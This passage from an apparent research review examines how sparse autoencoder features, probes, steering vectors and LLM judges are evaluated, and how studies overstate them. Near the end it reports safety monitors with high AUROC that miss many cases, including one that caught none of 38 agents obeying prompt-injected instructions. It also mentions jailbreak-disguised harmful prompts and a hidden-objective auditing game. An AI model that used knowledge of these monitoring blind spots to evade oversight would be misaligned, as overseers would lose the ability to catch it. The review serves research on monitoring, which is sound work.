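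According to the newer study, features drop out because TopK keeps only the k highest scores. If k is 2 and the three highest scores are 3.0, 1.02 and 1.01, a slight change of wording can swap the order of the last two and turn off a feature whose own score has barely changed. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%.

Both studies may be right about the SAEs they tested. Most of the dictionaries Tian and colleagues tested were not TopK, and those in the newer study were small and trained on at most 10 million tokens. The newer study's "rare" features also fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which makes them far more common than a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. Neither study measures how reliably a feature for a London borough fires.

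Small additions to a text can also turn off features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested SAEs for newer models, mainly the smallest Gemma 3. They compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding the adjective changed the set of active features much more than people's judgement of the object would suggest. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect the original features to stay on and some for "yellow" to be added. Some of the lost features may have represented something the adjective does change, such as a noun coming straight after "a", so the result doesn't directly measure how often the SAEs failed to detect the shovel.

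### How far do the repairs help?

Chanin and colleagues report that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE doesn't remove absorption and mostly replaces one kind of error with another. Letter features tended to be precise but miss many words in SAEs with few active features, and to catch more words but produce more false positives in SAEs with many.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training instead. They arrange the features in nested groups and train the smallest group to reconstruct each activation as closely as it can on its own. Suppose the "S" feature is in the inner group and "short" is outside it. If "S" stays silent on "short", the inner group outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), for a squared error of 2. If "S" fires at 1, the error is only 1. With the penalty in the table, absorption now reduces the penalty by 0.59λ but adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above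 about 1.7. Nesting doesn't discourage absorption between two features in the same group.

Matryoshka training encourages general features to fire on specific cases, but Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs still fell as the dictionaries grew. Returning to the older ReLU design doesn't look like a solution either. Its features recur more often between training runs, but they had the lowest sensitivity of the seven SAE types in Gemma 2 2B and were among the worst in Pythia 160M.

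Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained their SAEs on pairs of paraphrases, adding a penalty when a feature active on the original text fell below a competing feature on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of the less common features by 8.8 percentage points, with little loss of reconstruction quality. The method addresses only misses caused by rewording, and it has not yet been tried on a large public dictionary.

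An engineer can also leave the SAE as it is and use several features for one concept. One SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L, and the two together detected the letter much better than either alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that groups of features matched the attributes of birds better than single features if the method chose features that complemented each other. Adding the next-best matches instead made the results steadily worse. However, choosing a good group takes labelled examples, and an engineer who has those can train a probe directly on the activations. In the first-letter test, no SAE's best features performed as well as such a probe.

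## Do dictionary features beat simple and random baselines?

Identifying first letters is a narrow test, and SAE features might outperform probes on other concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage. Other researchers found that partly random SAEs came surprisingly close to trained ones on several standard measures. Defenders reply that the real use of SAEs is to find concepts researchers had not thought of, not to detect ones they can already name.

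### A toolkit test on 113 datasets

Each dataset labels texts by a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. For the main results, the researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded one layer's activations at the last token. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on these activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The SAE probes also used logistic regression, but only on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

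An SAE's reconstruction loses some information, so the team expected its probes to do worse when labelled data were plentiful. They hoped for an advantage in harder conditions. With ten labelled texts and about 3,500 numbers per activation, countless directions separate the two classes, and most of them do so by coincidence. A probe that chooses among a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to go wrong. The team tried four such conditions:

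| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | They trained on as few as 2 examples, and at most 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | They flipped up to half of the training labels |
| Shifted data | They tested eight tasks on texts of another kind, such as translations |

For scarce and unbalanced data, they used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They trained all five baselines, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples set aside for this choice) and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes improve on the baselines alone.

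The quiver test is fairer than counting the datasets on which some SAE probe comes first. Suppose a researcher has five baselines and six SAE probes, all equally good, so which one scores highest on the test data is a matter of chance. An SAE probe would come first on 6/11 of the datasets, or about 55%, even though the SAE probes add nothing. The quiver test would show an average gain of about zero, because she has to choose a probe before seeing the test scores.

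With plentiful, balanced data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average test score would have fallen slightly. In the harder conditions, she would have picked one on up to 40 datasets, with no meaningful average gain at any setting.

Validation data can't guide the choice of method when their labels are wrong or the test texts are of a different kind, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in these two conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in both. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all.

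All the SAE probes and baselines for a given model used the same layer. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' summary of the study, objected that this favours the baselines. For example, if the model represents a concept in a few features at layer 12 but spreads it over many at layer 20, using only layer 20 would hurt a probe limited to 16 features more than one that can use the whole activation. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted it would make much difference.

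### Stronger baselines, fewer wins

The same researchers, Kantamneni, Engels and others, had been more hopeful in a post a few months earlier. In that post, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across more than 60 datasets, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, they beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. The post called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but even by these figures they usually lost or tied. A note since added at the top describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

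Better baselines were one reason for the change. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues' *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), presented as preliminary work from Anthropic on a single dataset, had reported a slight advantage for SAE features. Its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

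The baselines, however, were still reading only the last token. The researchers therefore trained one that could use the whole text:

score = Σ aₜ (hₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σ exp(hₛ·q)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all the tokens. Training sets two lists of weights, q and v. The weights in q determine how much each token counts, and those in v determine what the probe detects there. If a long text mentions baseball once, q can give that mention nearly all the weight. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

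Across eight types of SAE released over about two years, probing performance was slightly better with newer types, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Harmful intent in new prompts

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They wanted to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the study of 113 datasets, so the two studies are not independent.

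The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training data. The test set included hard negatives, such as a harmful-looking request followed by an instruction that only asks for synonyms of its words. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on these new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap. These combinations were near perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on new ones, and the team had predicted the opposite.

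SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks, and the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed several such differences in format before the comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

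The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. Their reasons included other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something), and defects in SAEs such as missing features and absorption. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, replied that the probing test is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes restricted to a few features might not generalise better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If they don't, he sees that as a limitation of interpretability in general.

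Even a perfect dictionary could fail. Suppose it has a feature for each of 200 sports but none for sport as a whole. A probe restricted to 16 features would detect at most 16 of the sports, while an ordinary probe can combine all 200 directions.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use by reading the features' labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with a language model in place of people. The model ranked eight features by relevance to the task, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with how far the probes' AUROC had fallen when the data changed.

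A member of the DeepMind team answered that the linear probe's clear lead still counts against SAEs as practical tools. The team could not tell whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it. Marks is right that the result doesn't prove that the dictionary is incomplete. But under either explanation, an engineer can't rely on one feature to detect harmful intent.

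### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 3,200 random directions and built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up an average of about 20 of them. The most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

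They measured the quality of the reconstruction as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0.

All four types of SAE scored about 0.71 on reconstruction, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones. In this set-up, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data by learning only those.

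TopK did even better when every direction was equally common. It recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a variant that applies its limit across many activations at once, recovered 3 of the 3,200. In later experiments on language models, TopK had no such advantage. The artificial directions also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages don't estimate how many features a real dictionary would recover. But the results do show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

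### How well does a partly random SAE score?

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted SAE on real activations. The first had random decoder directions that training could not change. The second had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The third could learn its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

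The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns show how accurately the best one or five features detect concepts such as sentiment or profession. The last column shows whether swapping features can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing facts |
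|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The handicapped SAEs also had features that were easy to label. A language model given only the labels predicted whether a text would activate a feature with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. About 30% of the features with a random encoder scored above 70%.

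No single baseline equals fully trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" them is a little too strong. The SAE with random directions comes close in one-feature probing but is much worse at editing facts, and the baseline that comes close in editing is worse at probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They explained more variance in all 30.

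The limit of 0.8 also leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. Suppose r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the direction to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so it obeys the rule, but it already has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, f. The SAE's encoder can also learn freely. Raising the minimum similarity with r to 0.95, which caps similarity with f at about 0.31, lowered the score for one-feature probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and for editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores are still fairly high, so the looser limit explains only part of the result.

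The baselines are therefore good evidence that these tests can't validate a dictionary, but weaker evidence that trained dictionaries are arbitrary. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a test concept by chance. An engineer who finds a feature that detects baseball with 70% accuracy should compare it with the best feature in a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

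### Readable labels from a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, labels predicted the features' activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

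An SAE can learn a feature accurately labeled "baseball" from a model with random weights, even though the model has learned nothing about baseball. The model starts from the same list of numbers every time the word appears, and random layers seem to preserve much of that pattern. When the researchers instead gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

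The SAEs did differ in how abstract their features were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the activity. A feature that fires only on "baseball" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "inning", "pitcher" and six other words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random copies, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs capture more from a trained model. Their objection is to treating a high average label score as proof of it.

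### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs as tools for discovery in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that in the negative results on detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs look better when the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, someone who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can't train a probe for it, because she doesn't know what to label. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have picked it out beforehand, even if the concept itself is as familiar as surprise.

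Their main evidence is a 2025 study in which Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical summaries of texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, counting phrases, sorting texts by topic or using the summaries without an SAE. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. However, Movva is one of the position paper's two lead authors, and the listed baselines don't include a partly random SAE.

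Unreliable features do less harm in generating hypotheses than in detection. Once a researcher has used a feature to form the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks, she can have people label headlines for surprise and stop using the SAE. Her hypothesis may be correct even if the feature misses half of the surprising headlines. She needs a strict test, though, because about 500 of 10,000 features unrelated to clicks would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines generating many hypotheses with methods for testing many at once. It uses an existing SAE trained on a language model, which makes the approach practical for small datasets.

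Peng and colleagues also cite studies that used SAEs to compare models and examine human feedback. One found that a larger OLMo model handles archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", better than a smaller one. Another found that people's recorded preferences in some training data favoured toxic answers. A less certain example is Anthropic's account of how Claude plans its rhymes, since *Planning or Improvisation?* could not find the corresponding features in open models.

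Simpler methods did nearly as well as SAEs at finding faults in datasets. An SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space. Another feature flagged ungrammatical sentences that a grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Logistic regression could reveal both problems. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that SAEs made the search considerably easier because labels and tools for browsing features already existed. They also think their baseline method would miss a fault that was only the second or third most useful clue, because an ordinary probe gives only one direction, unlike an SAE.

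It is still uncertain whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Marks notes that searching training data by meaning was a good baseline in an "auditing game", where researchers look for a hidden objective in a model. This method needs no access to the model's activations. Researchers are still adopting SAEs. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* cites a 2026 study that uses them to generate hypotheses in social science, and *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the idea to images, cites 2026 work on models of epigenetic data. These uses show that researchers find the approach promising, but comparisons like Movva's are better evidence that it works.

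Discovery can also succeed when only some of a dictionary's features are useful, whereas detecting any concept a user names requires features for nearly all concepts. Missing features still matter for discovery, because checking a hypothesis can show that it is false but can't reveal concepts the dictionary missed. If a rare symptom predicts an illness and the dictionary has no feature for it, a researcher using the dictionary to search medical records may never learn that she missed the symptom.

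## Which tests exposed overclaiming, and when did the retest itself mislead?

A missing feature or a vector that backfires usually stays hidden until someone designs a test that can reveal it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, for example, compared two detectors that looked almost equally good until they had to reject texts that merely resembled the concept. Hard negatives like these are one of eight test designs that exposed overclaiming about representation engineering:

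| Design | Error it catches | A study that used it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concepts | The original examples were unusually easy | *AXBENCH* | 500 concepts, 10 requests and 14 strengths make 70,000 answers to judge per method and layer |
| Per-input results | A good average hides inputs on which the method backfires | Tan and colleagues | Almost nothing, since the scores already exist |
| Shifted data | A detector relies on quirks of its training texts | Levinstein and Herrmann | New labelled texts for each kind of shift |
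| Stronger baselines | A simpler method does as well | Kantamneni and colleagues | Time to tune the baselines as carefully as the new method |
| Control directions | Other vectors of similar strength have the same effect | Luo and colleagues | Hundreds of extra steering runs |
| Random models | A score is high even when the model has learned nothing | Heap and colleagues | A second set of SAEs to train |
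| Synthetic ground truth | Good reconstruction hides missing features | Korznikov and colleagues | Little computing, but the artificial data may not resemble real activations |
| Hard negatives | A detector responds to the topic or to typical words | Balasubramanian and Feizi | Look-alike texts to write and check for every concept |

Cost doesn't fully explain why original papers omit these tests. Reporting per-input results needs no new experiment, and *AXBENCH* puts the cost of 144 training examples for a new concept at about 0.8 cents.

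### Why the original evaluations missed these errors

The simplest reason for overclaiming is that researchers hand-pick concepts. If a method works on 40% of concepts, a researcher who tries 20 will find about eight that work, which is enough to fill a paper without anything in its tables looking wrong. Averages also hide the inputs on which a vector backfires, as they did in many of the forty datasets.

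Choosing the best of several strengths using the same answers that are scored can also make a useless vector look good, as the calculation for the 512 concepts showed. Keeping some data out of the tuning avoids this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven of their eleven forums, so the other layer and the remaining four forums gave a fairer test.

A steering vector can also pass the usual multiple-choice test but fail in the open-ended setting where people would use it. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, steered it towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the question listed the options "Yes" and "No", but refused when they removed the options and kept the rest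 of the question. This is only one question.

The paper proposes that tests of steering should use open-ended contexts, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparison between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. The probabilities matter because a single sampled answer can hide a large effect as well as exaggerate a small one. In a second example, the researchers told the model to be farsighted, steered it towards short-sightedness and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the word that settled the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and the words for taking the car now added up to about 56%. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words was short-sighted.

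For a larger test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They rescaled the log-likelihoods that the model gave to these continuations and measured

G₊ = average of (L₊′ − L₊)

G₋ = average of (L₋ − L₋′)

where L₊ and L₋ are the values for continuations with and without the behaviour, and a prime marks the steered model. Ideal steering makes both numbers positive. They concentrated on the continuations for which the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour, since a model that already prefers the right answer has little to gain.

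On the hardest quarter of continuations, inference-time intervention scored 0.08 on both measures for truthfulness. Contrastive activation addition did less well, scoring −0.02 and 0.05 for short-sightedness. Short-sighted continuations became slightly less likely, and farsighted ones fell further, so the gap between them still widened by 0.03. A multiple-choice test that measures only this gap would count the result as a success, even though both kinds of text became less likely.

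The retest used the original researchers' vectors and one of their models, so badly built vectors can't explain the weak results. But it covered only a few behaviours, and Llama might never write the continuations that GPT-4 supplied.

### What hard negatives change

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether trained tools such as SAEs reveal more than a search through stored activations. Their system, HARP, is a language-model agent with a database of 26 million activations and the text around each one. To detect a concept, it writes 25 pairs of contrasting sentences, computes a difference in means and scores each text by its highest-scoring token. They compared HARP with an activation oracle and with the SAE feature whose label defines the concept.

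| Detector | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

A hard negative for "references to JSON objects" might be code that handles data structures without using JSON. The oracle's score fell by 0.12 on hard negatives, so it probably relied partly on the topic.

The combined score hides this because it contains few hard negatives. Each concept had 36 ordinary negatives and, on average, about five hard ones. AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs, so the combined figure is roughly a weighted average:

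AUROC(all) ≈ (36 × AUROC(ordinary) + 4.8 × AUROC(hard)) / 40.8

Solving this for the ordinary negatives gives about 0.897 for HARP and 0.893 for the oracle. Nearly all the difference between them comes from the hard negatives.

The evidence is thin, however, because the study used only ten of the benchmark's 500 concepts and 48 hard negatives in total. Some concepts had only two hard negatives. If one of those two outscored every positive example, the concept's AUROC would fall by 0.5 and the average over ten concepts by 0.05, which is half of HARP's lead. The comparison also omits the word-counting classifier from *AXBENCH*, which scored 0.912 at the same layer on the full list of concepts. That classifier had labelled training texts and HARP didn't, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but it remains unclear how much of the task requires activations.

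### How far can one trust an LLM judge?

Most tests of steered text use an LLM judge, whose scores depend a good deal on its instructions. When the *AXBENCH* team tried a single prompt that covered everything, the judge usually didn't penalize a missing concept as long as the answer followed the request. The team therefore had the judge score the concept, relevance and fluency separately and explain each score before giving it. Even then, the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's.

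Judges agree with people most when the question has an obvious answer. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, people agreed with 99% of the judge's labels for sentiment and 97% for topic, but only 73% for fluency. The annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's label instead of choosing their own, which probably raised all three figures.

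Separate ratings in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) show a similar pattern. Thirty people rated 200 requests that Qwen 3.5 9B wrote with and without steering, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.80 for brevity but 0.44 for informality. People also agreed with each other much less about informality, so the vagueness of the concept may explain part of the judge's poor result. On a five-point scale, the judge scored the most strongly steered requests 1.76 points higher than the unsteered ones, while people scored them 1.54 points higher.

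Judges are more reliable for large differences than for small ones. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered models towards analogies, had 15 people rate its texts. Prompted text averaged 3.80, steered text 3.16 and literal text 1.32, the same order as in the judge's scores. The people's and judge's scores for individual items had a correlation of 0.66 overall, but only 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, where steering had little effect and the texts were harder to tell apart.

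A replication may also get a different result just because it uses a different judge. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports agreement of 0.51 between people and its judge and 0.39 between judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some papers check their judge against only one person, so when the two disagree, it is impossible to tell which is wrong. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge was 94% accurate, but it treats one annotator's labels as the truth. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared its judge with one postgraduate student on 50 answers and found fairly good agreement (about 0.70). It also warns that researchers often use the same model to generate text and to grade it.

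Whether the judge misjudges every method at the same rate matters more than its overall agreement with people. Suppose prompting and steering each succeed on half of the answers, and the judge never passes a failure. If it misses 10% of the prompted successes and 30% of the steered ones, prompting scores 45% and steering scores 35%, even though they work equally well. A judge that missed 20% of both would score each at 40%, correctly showing no difference. Researchers should therefore report the judge's agreement with people separately for each method. When their judge matched people poorly, Luo and colleagues took the safest course and didn't rely on its scores.

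### When the retest is at fault

A negative result can come from a poor choice of layer. Yang and colleagues tested every single-layer method at layer 20 because three of the methods were originally trained and tested there. They didn't search for a better layer for the other methods. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller Gemma model but only 48% through the larger one. In the smaller model, two recent methods, HiDRA and ODESteer, raised the overall English score by 0.04 and 0.03, barely more than the −0.01 change from a control vector built from shuffled labels. These results are a reason to be cautious about using the two methods at layer 20, but they are weak evidence that the methods don't work at other layers.

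A retest can also mislead if its range of steering strengths is too narrow. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features need different strengths to produce the same effect. At deep layers, the required strength exceeded the largest one tested, so a null result there could mean only that the steering was too weak.

Too little training data can make a good method look useless. The LoRA that Yang and colleagues trained raised the larger model's overall score by just 0.09 with 24 labelled examples per concept, but by 0.69 with 144. Difference in means keeps more of its effect when data are scarce, so a retest with few examples would favour it over methods that may work better with more data.

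SAE results also depend on labels and dictionaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the feature labels in *AXBENCH*. Bad labels explain much of the poor detection score but not the poor steering score, which hardly changed when the researchers chose features by their activity on training examples rather than by their labels. No SAEs existed for the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, so the researchers steered it with SAEs trained on the base model.

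Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement across about two years of SAE designs. Someone who blames a failure on an old SAE dictionary should therefore show that a newer one succeeds, and someone who blames a small model should show the same for a larger one. Larger models are sometimes easier to steer, but Da Silva and colleagues also found a method that helped some models and made a much larger one worse.

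### What a failed retest has to show

A retest should first reproduce the original result with the original model, data and measure. If it can't, a failure on new concepts could come from the method or from the researchers setting it up wrongly. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helped the original Llama model before they tested it on other models, which makes its failures on those models easier to believe.

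Reproducing the published scores matters just as much when a retest defends a method. Even without their filter, Arad and colleagues got much higher scores for SAE features than *AXBENCH* had reported. They suggest that the judge may have been unstable or that their requests may have differed from the original ones, which the *AXBENCH* team had not released. The published scores are therefore a poor baseline for judging the filter. Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement is easier to interpret because they first got scores close to the published ones with the original labels.

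Balasubramanian and Feizi also steered with their concept vectors, and HARP scored 0.20 against 0.02 for SAE features. This tenfold lead is not good evidence until someone explains why the SAE features did so badly, since they had scored 0.140 at the same layer in the original benchmark. Picking the best strength for each concept should have raised the SAE score, and Balasubramanian and Feizi don't describe setting aside separate requests for the final test. They also used a different judge and only ten concepts, nine of which scored zero with an SAE feature at every strength.

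A retest also needs a concept that the method should be able to steer towards. Someone who reports that a method can't steer a model towards sarcasm, for example, should show that the same code can steer that model towards baseball. They should also check that the model can be sarcastic when asked. If neither the vector nor a prompt produces sarcasm, the model may be incapable of sarcasm, or the judge may not recognise it.

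The researcher should then give the method a fair search over layers and strengths, using separate data from the data she scores. If the best strength is the largest one she tried, she should extend the range. Da Silva and colleagues' search found settings that worked for more than half of the apparent failures of function vectors. The failures that remained after the search are stronger evidence against the method.

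The retest must also be large enough to detect the claimed effect. Suppose the original paper reports that steering raises the rate of some behaviour from 50% to 60%. With 50 independent prompts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. A retest of this size that finds no difference is still compatible with the original gain. With 1,000 prompts in each condition, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and a result near zero would clearly contradict the claim, at least for those prompts.

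How much tuning a retest needs depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a published recipe works for any concept, an engineer can follow the recipe exactly and count every failure against it. She doesn't have to check whether a neighbouring token would have worked, as it did for fears in Llama 3.1 8B. If the claim is only that a good direction exists, a failure at one layer proves very little, and she has to search much more widely before concluding that the model has none.

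## What should papers report about missed cases and concept coverage?

Readers would need fewer retests if original papers reported how many true cases a detector misses and what share of a sampled list of concepts a method works on. Medicine has had a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability still has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. A standard for representation engineering could borrow most of its items from other fields, and many would take almost no extra work to report.

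### Missed cases at a stated rate of false alarms

For each concept and each kind of data, a paper on a detector should report the false negative rate at a stated false positive rate. Many papers report AUROC instead. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. That is reasonable for measuring how much information the activations contain, which is the paper's purpose, and the paper includes a caution that its scores don't show how a deployed monitor would perform. But anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at that threshold.

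Suppose the scores of baseball texts and of other texts form two bell curves of equal width, with averages d' standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d' of 2.33. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average of the other texts. That is also the average of the baseball texts, so half of them score below the threshold and the detector misses them.

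| AUROC | Missed at a 5% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 2% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so researchers have to measure how many cases a monitor misses. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of them. A monitor for refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but detected 72%. A third monitor was meant to detect AI agents obeying instructions that an attacker had planted in their data. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases.

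One likely reason for the third result is that the 5% limit on false alarms applied to all ten attempts at a task combined, while the AUROC treated each attempt separately. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. A paper should state whether its false positive rate is per token, per reply or per task.

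A paper should also report the false positive rate measured on test data, which can differ from the target. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false positives produced 19% to 20%. Updating the model can also raise the rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a case in which a probe's AUROC rose by 0.003 after an update, while its false positive rate at a threshold set for 1% became almost six times as high.

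Precision, the share of flagged texts that are flagged correctly, doesn't show how many cases a probe misses. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), tightening the allowed false positive rate of a probe for medical risks from 10% to 1% raised precision from 92% to 97%, but the share of risky texts it caught fell from 52% to 12%. Precision also depends on how common risky texts are. These figures imply that about 70% of the test texts were risky. If only 100 of 10,000 texts were risky, the stricter setting would catch 12 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, for a precision of 11%.

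Reporting the miss rate separately for each kind of data matters because an overall rate can hide a failure on one kind. If a detector misses 2% of 900 newspaper reports about baseball and 50% of 100 radio commentaries, its overall miss rate is 6.8%. Most of the work is in getting labelled examples of each kind, after which the calculation takes minutes.

### What no misses in fifty can show

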